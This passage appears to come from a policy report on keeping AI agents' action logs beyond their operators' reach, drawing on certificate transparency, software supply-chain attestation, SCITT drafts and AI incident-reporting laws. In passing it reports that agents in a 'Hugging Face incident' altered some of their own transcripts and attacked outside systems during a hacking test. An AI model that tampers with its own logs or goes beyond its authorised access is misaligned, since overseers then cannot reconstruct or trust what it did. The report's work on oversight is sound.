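An agent may also have more power over its log than a pilot has over a flight recorder. A pilot who pulls the recorder's circuit breaker leaves a gap in the recording, but an agent that can write to its log can remove one entry and leave the rest. The agents in the Hugging Face incident altered some of their transcripts. The comparison with aviation therefore works only if the log is kept where the agent can't edit it or switch it off.

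The protection for pilots fits this case less well. Moreau might speak more openly to an investigator who could not punish anyone, and staff names in the log deserve some privacy. But Larch Timber wants 8,400 euros back, and an investigation aimed only at prevention would not recover the money. Larch Timber would still need access to the underlying records for its claim.

The hardest practical difference between flight recordings and agent records is volume. Two pilots talking nonstop for 25 hours at 150 words a minute would produce 225,000 words, or roughly 300,000 tokens, and NTSB staff could listen to all of it. A single transcript from the Hugging Face incident could run to millions of tokens. A proposed investigation board for agents could not read every record it received, but it should still take custody of the full set before anyone narrows it down.

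## How software supply chains use public logs

Accident investigators take custody of a flight recorder after an accident. Websites face a stricter rule, because browsers reject a security certificate unless public log operators have promised to list it. Anyone who issues a false certificate therefore can't use it against most people without making it public. If agents worked this way, the furniture maker's bank would refuse any payment that the invoice agent had not first logged with an outsider.

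### The DigiNotar breach

A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. When someone opens Gmail, the browser uses the certificate to check that it has reached Google and not an impostor. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements, and an authority that browsers trust can generally sign one for any website.

In July 2011, an intruder in the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued a fraudulent certificate for Google's websites. Investigators from the security company Fox-IT counted at least 531 fraudulent certificates in all. Users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, encountered the Google certificate, probably while someone was intercepting their traffic. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it could find, but did not tell the public. The Google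 certificate came to light in late August, when an Iranian user's Chrome browser displayed a warning because it had a built-in list of the authorities that Google used.

DigiNotar kept most of its logs on the servers that the intruder had broken into. Fox-IT found signs of tampering and concluded that a lack of suspicious entries did not show that nothing had happened, much as Zhao later proved for agents' logs. Nobody could produce a reliable list of what DigiNotar had signed. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and it went bankrupt in September.

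### Certificate Transparency step by step

Google engineers responded by designing a system of public logs. The project's website, Certificate Transparency, describes the procedure:

1. A website's owner asks a certificate authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the owner controls the domain name.
2. The authority creates a precertificate, which contains the same information as the certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
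3. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log immediately returns a signed promise to list it within a set time, usually 24 hours.
4. The authority copies these promises into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the owner.
5. When someone visits the site, the browser looks for promises from logs it trusts. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
6. Services called monitors read the logs and alert domain owners to new certificates in their names.

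A certificate has to contain the log operators' promises to record it, but the operators need to see a certificate before they can make those promises. The certificate authority therefore sends them a precertificate first. Each log is a Merkle tree, so monitors can detect if an operator later removes an entry.

A log lists false certificates as well as genuine ones. The domain owner has to spot the false ones, because only the owner knows which certificates it ordered. Similarly, an alert that a customer's agent had changed Larch Timber's bank account to one ending 7730 would mean nothing to most people, but Larch Timber would recognise the fraud immediately.

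The alert would have to arrive quickly. Seven and a half minutes passed between the change of account and the payment, so a log that can take up to 24 hours to list new entries could be far too slow. The furniture maker would also need to delay the first payment to any new account long enough for the supplier to object.

### How the logs exposed Symantec

On 14 September 2015, Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs, where it appeared because Chrome already required logging for that class of certificate, although not yet for others.

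Symantec said its staff had been running tests, and reported 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google then searched the logs for a few minutes and found several more. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domain names that nobody had registered.

Symantec's first account of its own conduct was badly incomplete, and Google could show this without asking for access to Symantec's systems. Wijk and colleagues, by contrast, needed OpenAI's permission to look for missing transcripts.

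Google required Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017, Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, found additional improper certificates in the logs. Symantec sold its certificate business later that year, and Chrome stopped trusting the last of Symantec's old certificates in 2018.

### Why the browser's refusal works

Certificate authorities had little reason to log anything voluntarily. Logging mostly makes it harder for the authority itself to misbehave. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) points out that it doesn't make the authority's own customers safer, because an attacker can go to a different authority.

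Google had leverage because Chrome is the most popular browser and few website owners would pay for a certificate that Chrome rejects. But if Chrome had blocked too many websites, its users would have switched to another browser. Google therefore made logging easy first, and Chrome did not require it for all new public certificates until 2018. FreeIPA's *Using Certificate Transparency logs*, a training text, attributes compliance to browsers' refusal to accept unlogged certificates.

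Browser makers can also punish an authority for other failures. Chrome and Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust after November 2024 over concerns about its compliance with security standards.

One of Google's concessions weakened the system by letting browsers accept a log's promise to add a certificate instead of proof that the certificate was already there. Waiting for proof would have delayed new certificates by up to a day. If dishonest logs signed the promises, a dishonest authority could use a certificate that never appears in public. Chrome requires promises from two logs, or three for certificates valid for more than 180 days, so the authority would need that many dishonest logs. Chrome also checks a small sample of promises against Google's own records, which may reveal the cheating afterwards. A custodian of agents' records could also break its promises, so somebody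 should occasionally ask it to produce a record for which it has issued a receipt.

### When nobody reads the log

From February 2024 to August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service that helps computers find websites. Cloudflare, the internet company that runs the service, had not authorised them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the company learned of the certificates from outside reports and has no evidence that anyone misused them. According to Cyber Security News, Windows and Microsoft's Edge browser trusted the certificates by default.

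The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare had not checked the logs properly. "We failed three times," the company admitted, as Red Hot Cyber reports. The first certificate was about a year and a half old by the time the public found out. Cloudflare runs one of the logs that Chrome accepts, so it knew how the system worked. A timber seller like Larch Timber cannot be expected to do better than Cloudflare, which is a good reason to send it alerts automatically instead of asking it to search a log.

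### Sigstore and signed build records

Software developers face a similar problem when they install packages written by strangers. Sigstore, a free service that the Linux Foundation announced in 2021, lets a package's author log in with an ordinary account and receive a certificate that lasts ten minutes. The author signs the package with a new key, records the signature in a public log and discards the key. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, and an author who watches the log can notice signatures somebody else made in their name.

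Sigstore records are not required as universally as browsers require certificate logging. When npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, began showing Sigstore-backed build records in 2023, people could still install packages that lacked them. Such a record helps a careful user, but an attacker can publish a package without one.

A signature also does not show how the program was built. The in-toto framework records this. The project's owner signs a plan that lists each step, who may perform it and which files it may use. Whoever performs a step then signs a record containing fingerprints of the files that went in and came out. A verifier checks that the source code approved in one step is the code the next step turned into a program.

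SLSA, a set of security levels for software builds that Google proposed in 2021, grades builds by who writes this record. The first build level requires only that a record exist. At the second, the service that builds the program must generate and sign the record. At the third, that service must also keep the signing key where the developer's build instructions cannot reach it. The build service is then a second writer, like the ledger that Dai and colleagues placed outside the harness. An agent whose harness signs its own log would be at roughly the first level, because the program that holds the key is the one whose trustworthiness is in question.

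### SolarWinds and the valid signature

SolarWinds sells network management software called Orion. In 2020, attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence were running malware on the computer that built Orion. The malware waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the infected program with its genuine key, and as many as 18,000 customers downloaded it. The security company FireEye discovered the attack that December.

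The signature was valid, and a public log would have listed the infected update as a genuine SolarWinds release. A build record might not have helped either, if the software had taken the source code's fingerprint before the malware swapped the file. Building the program again on a separate machine can expose the attack. With invented fingerprints, the comparison would look like this:

| Build | Source code recorded | Program produced |
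|---|---|---|
| on the infected machine | 4a1 | 9d2 |
| on a separate machine | 4a1 | 9c7 |

The same source should give the same program, so if two builds differ, something must have interfered with one of them. This check works only if the developers have removed harmless differences, such as the time of the build.

Agents are harder to check this way because a language model may act differently each time it runs. Running the invoice agent again on the forged email would not establish what it did on 4 March, so the second record has to come from someone who was recording that morning. Even a perfectly signed log would show only that the genuine agent changed the account, not whether Larch Timber had asked for the change.

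After an attack, logs are still useful for finding out what happened. Bortzmeyer (2026) argues in *RFC 9943* that there is no miracle solution to attacks on the software supply chain, but that people can at least make software traceable.

### Carrying the idea over to agents

The document that Bortzmeyer discusses, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It extends certificate logging to signed statements about other products. The architecture is called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a log. The log checks the statement against published rules, stores it and returns a receipt. Microsoft already offers a log of this type, which rejects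 statements that break its rules.

Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, assigns these roles for agents. The table compares them with the roles for certificates:

| Role | Certificates | Emirdag's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| signs the item | certificate authority | operator of the agent |
| keeps the log | log operator | independent evidence custodian |
| refuses unlogged items | browser | nobody |
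| looks for bad items | domain owner, monitors | auditor, regulator, insurer or business partner |

The third row shows the weak point in Emirdag's proposal. Certificate authorities log their certificates because major browsers reject unlogged ones. The proposal copies the log but has no equivalent refusal, because its verifiers check records only after the event.

The April 2026 version also requires the operator to create one record for every "material action", such as moving money, changing a contract or opening regulated data. Each record has a number and continues a hash chain, and the custodian rejects any that are out of order. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Emirdag concedes that a custodian and an operator who collude can still fabricate records.

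Emirdag works for Veridic, which published the record format in its *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026) but keeps its custody system proprietary. The company could profit if operators had to hire a custodian. That is a reason to examine the proposal's claims about completeness more closely, though not an argument against hiring a custodian.

According to Emirdag, a gap in the numbering reveals a suppressed record even if someone has compromised the software that captures the agent's actions. But as with any numbering, an event that the furniture maker never records leaves no gap. The firm could also argue that the change of account was not material, because Emirdag's list covers hard-to-undo changes to outside systems, while the supplier database is the firm's own and easy to edit. Emirdag advises treating anything with consequences visible outside the firm as material, which should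 cover this case, but the operator decides what counts as material.

The timing rule has a similar limit. An operator must submit each record within five minutes of capturing it, but the operator also enters the capture time. A verifier should instead rely on the time in the custodian's receipt and compare it with the payment time in the bank's records. If the custodian received the record of an approval an hour after the bank paid, the operator may have invented the approval.

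### Other drafts on agent records

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) distinguishes self-recording, where the agent writes its own log, from independent recording by a gateway or another program with its own signing key. Sharif says agents with little or no verified identity may record themselves, but the others should have an independent recorder, reasoning that such a recorder has no incentive to leave anything out. That holds if the agent is the suspect, but a gateway owned by the furniture maker is subject to the furniture maker's incentives.

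Sharif also requires agents to write some records before they act. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, an agent would have to log permission for a payment before making it and log the result afterwards. A log written only afterwards cannot prove that anyone checked the payment before it went out.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft by Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), proposes that the user, the agent and the outside service each keep records. The service records the request it received, regardless of what the agent reports. For the 4 March payment, that service is the bank.

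Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, labels each result as either observed by the control point through which the action passed or only claimed by the agent's software. Mih also requires records of blocked actions, which would have preserved the refused tool calls that SWE-agent dropped. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, promises only a record of what an agent "was recorded as doing".

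None of these drafts is binding. Anybody can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. In late November 2026, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed the general architecture as the group's only finished standard. Fifteen of the 39 related documents mentioned agents in their titles, and the working group had adopted none of them. One was only a notice that its author had abandoned a scheme for agent payments.

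The drafts also change quickly. Emirdag issued a new version on 12 October, and Mih's draft reached version 06 on 24 November. The May version of Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft was due to expire on 19 November. An operator that builds its logging around one of these formats today may have to rebuild it.

### Who could refuse an unlogged action

The refusal needs someone whose cooperation the agent cannot do without. Munoz (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, supplies a useful part of the mechanism, a signed decision to allow or deny an action before it happens. The record is tied to the exact content of the request, so a permit for 8,400 euros to account 2218 would not fit a payment to account 7730. Someone outside the firm could demand such a permit, with a custodian's receipt, before carrying out the action:

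| Who could refuse | What they could block | How an operator might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| a bank, or a payment network that sets rules for many banks | a payment whose receipt is missing or does not match | let the agent use an employee's password |
| the recipient's mail gateway | an agent's email without a receipt | send it from an employee's account |
| a cloud host that runs the supplier database | a change to bank details without a receipt | move the database to its own computers |

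A browser can recognize a certificate when it receives one, but a bank may be unable to tell an agent's payment from Moreau's, which makes the first two workarounds possible. The bank could avoid this problem by requiring a receipt for every large business payment, whoever made it. This would be simpler to enforce but would burden firms that have no agents.

A single bank that introduced such a rule might lose customers to its competitors, just as Chrome risked losing users. A payment network is better placed because it can impose the rule on all its members at once. In an encouraging precedent, Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their emails since 2024, and senders had to comply because so many of their recipients use those services.

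Larch Timber would still have lost its money if the bank had refused payments that didn't match the log. An honest log would have shown a payment to account 7730, the request would have matched, and the bank would have paid the thief. The receipt would only have guaranteed that evidence of the payment existed outside the firm, and the bank already has that evidence. It would be more useful here for the database host to refuse unlogged changes, because the change of account would then have to appear in a log from which Larch Timber could receive an alert.

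Refusal also means that the furniture maker cannot pay anybody if the custodian's system fails. Public logs have had such failures. Educated Guesswork describes an outage in November 2023 in which Cloudflare's log missed the deadline for thousands of certificates. Certificate authorities can choose among several logs, and firms would need the same choice of custodians.

### What a public log gives away

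Public certificate logs reveal more than their users sometimes expect. acmeprotocol.dev's *CT (Certificate Transparency)* warns that anyone can search them for the names of a company's internal computers. A public log of the furniture maker's payments would be much worse, since competitors could see its suppliers and prices. Emirdag notes that even if the contents were hidden, the agent's identity and the times and numbers of its records would still show how busy it is.

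A log that only selected people can read protects the firm better than a public one, but it loses some of the openness that helped expose Symantec. Ayer could search the certificate logs without anyone's permission. With a restricted log, somebody has to decide in advance who may read it, and may leave out the person who would have noticed the problem.

Companies that want to keep internal names out of the certificate logs can use a private certificate authority, as acmeprotocol.dev suggests. They configure their own computers to accept its certificates, so the certificates never appear in the public logs. Much of an agent's work is private in the same way. If the furniture maker runs its own supplier database, no outsider can refuse the change of account, and the firm could obtain a receipt for every payment without ever logging that change.

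## What the law requires AI companies to keep and disclose

A law could require the furniture maker to log changes to its own supplier database, where no outsider can refuse an unlogged change. The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan, but not software that pays invoices, so the Act would not require the furniture maker to log what its agent did on 4 March. In the United States, the new state laws cover only the developers of the most powerful models and are mainly about catastrophes.

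| Rule | Records that must exist | Who holds them | What triggers disclosure | How fast | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems: binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | automatic logs, for at least six months | provider and operator, if they control the logs | an authority's request, or a serious incident | no fixed limit for requests; 2 to 15 days for incidents | fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover |
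| EU code of practice: voluntary | documents about serious incidents, for at least five years | the model's developer | a serious incident | 2 to 15 days | no fine for breaking the code itself, but fines for breaking the Act |
| California's SB 53: binding since January 2026 | a public safety framework and risk summaries; redacted text for five years | the model's developer | a critical safety incident, or the end of a quarter | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | up to $1 million per violation |
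| New York's RAISE Act: binding from January 2027 | a public safety framework | the model's developer | a safety incident | 72 hours | up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |

None of these rules names an outside custodian.

### Logs of high-risk systems in the EU

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs must help companies identify risks and monitor the system in use, but as Zhao points out, the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. It lists specific records only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. A similar list for payment agents would need to include every change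 of account.

*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum by the maker of a logging tool, argues that the Act requires records that an outsider can check without trusting the operator. That would be a better rule than the one the EU adopted. Article 12 does not mention a seal, a witness or a second writer, so a log that the operator can edit may well satisfy it.

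Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the operator. Six months would have been long enough for Larch Timber, which complained after forty days, but it is much shorter than the three to six years that brokers must keep most of their records.

Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Suppose the furniture maker rents an agent that ranks job applicants. The software platform that sells the agent stores the harness's log, the model's developer stores a copy of each model call, and the furniture maker has only the final rankings. The platform must keep its log because it is the provider, while the furniture maker has almost nothing to keep. The developer is neither the provider nor the operator of this system, so Articles 19 and 26 do not cover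 its copies.

Limiting the duty to logs under a company's control avoids unfairly punishing it for losing logs it never had, but also lets it reduce its duty by arranging not to control them. The law does not require anyone to make sure that somebody keeps the logs. The wording could also discourage outside custody. If a company deposits its only copy of a log in an archive that does not let it delete records, it may argue that the log is no longer under its control. A simple fix would be to require the provider and the operator to agree in writing who keeps each log.

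Under Article 21, an authority that gives reasons can demand access to the logs a provider controls, but the article sets no deadline. A rejected job applicant cannot use Article 21. Another part of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, but the operator writes the explanation, and the right does not include access to the log behind it.

### Serious incidents in the EU

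Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident without waiting for a request. The term covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it finds a likely link between its system and the incident, normally no later than 15 days after the provider or operator becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report, so it cannot delay because its investigation is unfinished.

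The article also forbids the provider to alter the system before telling the authorities if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An airline has a similar duty to leave wreckage alone. However, the rule does not expressly mention the system's logs.

An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed most of this. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 also covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates. Systems already on the market by then generally have to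 comply only if their design changes significantly.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models inside agents. Developers of the most powerful ones must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the office among the Omnibus changes.

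A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer that signs it promises a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. It also promises updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Developers that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

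Of these rules, only the code sets both a reporting deadline and a retention period for incident documents. The developer keeps those documents and decides which transcripts to include in them. If OpenAI had documented its agents' attack on Hugging Face using only the 80 or so transcripts it first selected for outside investigators, it could have complied with a five-year retention rule while omitting most of the evidence.

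### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months. They may redact what they publish but must explain the redactions and keep the removed text for five years. The law does not require them to log what their agents do.

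California's law requires AI companies to report "critical safety incidents", but defines them narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, that counts even without injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In the year's best-known agent incident, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test and, as far as is publicly known, injured nobody. The law may therefore not have required anyone to report the attack to California.

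New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois has since enacted its own law on frontier models, the most capable ones, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California's choices in applying SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

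### The White House accord and the FTC

The US government has no general law on the records of AI agents. Its main instrument is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

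*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

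The deadline is for hiring the auditor. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the commitments in that list do not mention access to logs. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor had read any transcripts. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups warned the Senate that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. They want audits to be mandatory and independent.

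The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can compel disclosure. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands are binding, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce them. But a subpoena can obtain only records that the company has made and kept, and the FTC began its inquiry because it suspected violations, so subpoenas cannot replace routine logging.

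### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the three strongest bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over who examines the evidence. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

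| Proposal | Records that would have to exist | Who would hold them | What would trigger disclosure | How fast | What would happen on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | safety frameworks, incident reports and audit reports | the developer, with copies of some reports at the Commerce Department | an incident or a scheduled audit | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger; audits yearly | up to $1 million per violation per day |
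| MONITOR Act | results of model evaluations | the developer and its outside evaluators | a planned release | before release | no approval to release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | results of government tests | the developer and the government | internal or external deployment | before deployment | an order blocking the model |
| AI AGENT Act | real-time records of the agent's actions | the agent's provider, which gives them to the user | the agent's actions | no limit for handing them over | FTC penalties or loss of registration |

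The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the most detail about records, though Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill and the details may change. The July text makes loss of control a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the text's four types of incident require no harm, and that reports are due within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier federal draft. Members of the public could also report incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face would not have to wait for the developer to do so.

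Large developers would also need an annual audit by a firm in which they have no financial interest, and they could not make the firm's pay depend on the result. The auditor would get access to all records reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer could restrict "note-taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises.

Those restrictions would protect trade secrets, but they would also stop the developer's auditor from becoming a second custodian of the records. A listed company's auditor fills that role by keeping its working papers. Without notes or copies, the developer's auditor could remember a damaging transcript but not produce it. The bill requires the developer to keep the auditor's report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but has no similar requirement for the logs the auditor read.

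The bill sets stricter rules for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed verification organisation would assess them continually and report at least every six months. Security restrictions would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the report would have to describe any important limit on access. The developer and the regulator would receive the report at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the regulator saw it. These rules address several weaknesses in the terms OpenAI set for its outside investigators, but they leave the original records with the developer.

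The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, partly because it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would see models before companies used them internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents were not part of a public product. Most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months.

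The AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, is closer to Larch Timber's problem because it deals with ordinary transactions. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the bill covers agents that shop, manage accounts and do similar tasks for consumers on large online platforms. The agents' providers would have to register with the FTC and maintain "real-time auditable records".

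Under the June draft, the agent would keep these records and give them to the user unless the user had told it to delete them, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026). This is the only proposal here that sends an agent's own action records to the person it acts for. It would not help Larch Timber, which is neither a consumer nor the agent's user. The bill would also have agents enter a platform through a separate interface. The platform could then tell an agent's order from a person's, which a bank often cannot do, and keep its own record of the order.

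### When to release records

Depending on the instrument, a company may have to release records on request, after an incident, or continuously as the agent works. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is a useful test because its dates are known.

A right to ask would have done little at first, because nobody outside OpenAI knew there was anything to ask about. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it still did not know whose agents were responsible (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so it had no company to send a request to until OpenAI contacted it.

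The due date for an incident report depends heavily on when the reporting period begins. The table applies four deadlines to three possible starting dates, assuming the event counts as an incident and the rule had been in force. The seven-day limit comes from the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

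| Deadline | Clock starts 26 May, when a team notices unauthorised messages | Clock starts 5 July, when OpenAI takes a compromised service offline | Clock starts 19 July, when OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act) | 29 May | 8 July | 22 July |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 31 May | 10 July | 24 July |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | 2 June | 12 July | 26 July |
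| 15 days (SB 53) | 10 June | 20 July | 3 August |

The date the reporting period started matters more here than whether it lasted three days or 15. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. If the period started on 19 July, OpenAI told the public before every deadline, on 21 July, and the reporting rules would have changed nothing. Even the longest deadline would have required a report a month before the attack if the period started on 26 May.

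Under most of these rules, the reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers or becomes aware of an incident, or learns enough to believe that one has occurred. That starting point is open to dispute when one team has seen the warning signs and the people in charge of incidents have not. A better rule would list events that start the deadline automatically, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. Even then, an early report might not have prevented the attack, since a regulator would still have had to understand the warning and persuade OpenAI to stop the test.

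Continuous release would have given outsiders the agents' messages from the start and prevented OpenAI from choosing which transcripts to preserve. But OpenAI's own staff saw some of the messages in May and did not foresee the attack, so outsiders who had to read tens of thousands of them might have missed it too. Streaming everything to a regulator would also expose a lot of private activity that involves no wrongdoing.

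The three triggers suit different powers of custody. Sealing and storage should be continuous, because nobody knows in advance which records will matter. Release can usually wait for an incident or a justified request. For the furniture maker, this would mean depositing a sealed copy of each entry as the agent writes it, and opening the entries for 4 March when Larch Timber disputes the payment.

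### Whether reporting duties discourage looking

A company has to report only the incidents it knows about, so a reporting duty may give it a reason not to look for them. Suppose that any incident that becomes known costs a company $10 million in investigations and lost customers, and that outsiders discover one in five unreported incidents. A company that doesn't monitor its agents would then lose an average of $2 million per incident, compared with $10 million if it monitored them and reported what it found.

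This leaves out the benefits of monitoring, which can be large. OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure, so it had good reason to catch them. But a company gains less from discovering an incident that hurts only outsiders, and verifiers most need reports of those incidents.

One solution is to make monitoring itself compulsory. The AI Act already requires operators to monitor high-risk systems and providers to collect and analyse data about them throughout each system's lifetime. A good monitoring duty would specify which events to check and how often, and require a record of each check even when it found nothing. The company could then face a penalty for a missing check even if nobody could prove that it knew about the incident.

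Another solution is a safe harbour, which reduces or removes the penalty for a company that reports promptly. US aviation has had one for decades. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it has learned. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually not fine them or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary reporting system for AI modelled on aviation's (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

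In the example above, a safe harbour that lowered the cost of a prompt report from $10 million to $4 million would not be enough by itself. A higher penalty for unreported incidents could do the rest:

| Rule | Cost if the company monitors and reports | Average cost if it does not monitor |
|---|---|---|
| duty to report | $10 million | $2 million |
| duty to report, with a safe harbour | $4 million | $2 million |
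| the same, and a cost of $30 million if outsiders find the incident first | $4 million | $6 million |

The higher penalty would have to cover incidents that the company missed because of poor monitoring. If it applied only to deliberate concealment, a company could avoid it by not monitoring for incidents.

The safe harbour should also depend on preserving the records. Otherwise the furniture maker could report "an error in supplier data", delete the log and escape a fine. The safe harbour should not cancel the victim's claim either. If the furniture maker reported the changed account the same day, a regulator might sensibly waive the fine, but the firm would still owe Larch Timber 8,400 euros.

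Employees can reveal what a company has seen but not reported. SB 53 protects staff who disclose serious dangers if they assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Such protection could have mattered to the OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' messages early.

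A whistleblower can tell a regulator that evidence exists without taking the records, by naming the team, the date and the kind of log. That makes it much harder for the company to claim it never had a record that is now missing. The regulator still has to ask for the record before the company deletes it.

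## How outsiders can hold records without exposing private data

If an outside custodian already had a copy of a record, the company could no longer destroy the only evidence. But the custodian would also hold much private information. The furniture maker's log contains staff names, suppliers' bank accounts and the prices it pays for timber. Other agents' logs may contain passwords, medical details or a model's written reasoning, which AI companies often treat as a trade secret. A custodian that served a thousand firms would attract thieves and litigants seeking to subpoena the records.

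*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) points out that tamper-evident logs make the privacy problem worse, because they are hard to delete by design and firms keep them for years. Private data is therefore safest if it never enters the log. For example, an entry can identify which password an agent used without containing the password itself. But the log has to include the account number if it is to help settle a dispute about where money went.

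### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that it had copied the newspaper's articles to build ChatGPT. The Times and other publishers wanted to see users' conversations, which could show how often the chatbot repeated their work. OpenAI was still deleting some of those conversations at users' request or because of privacy laws.

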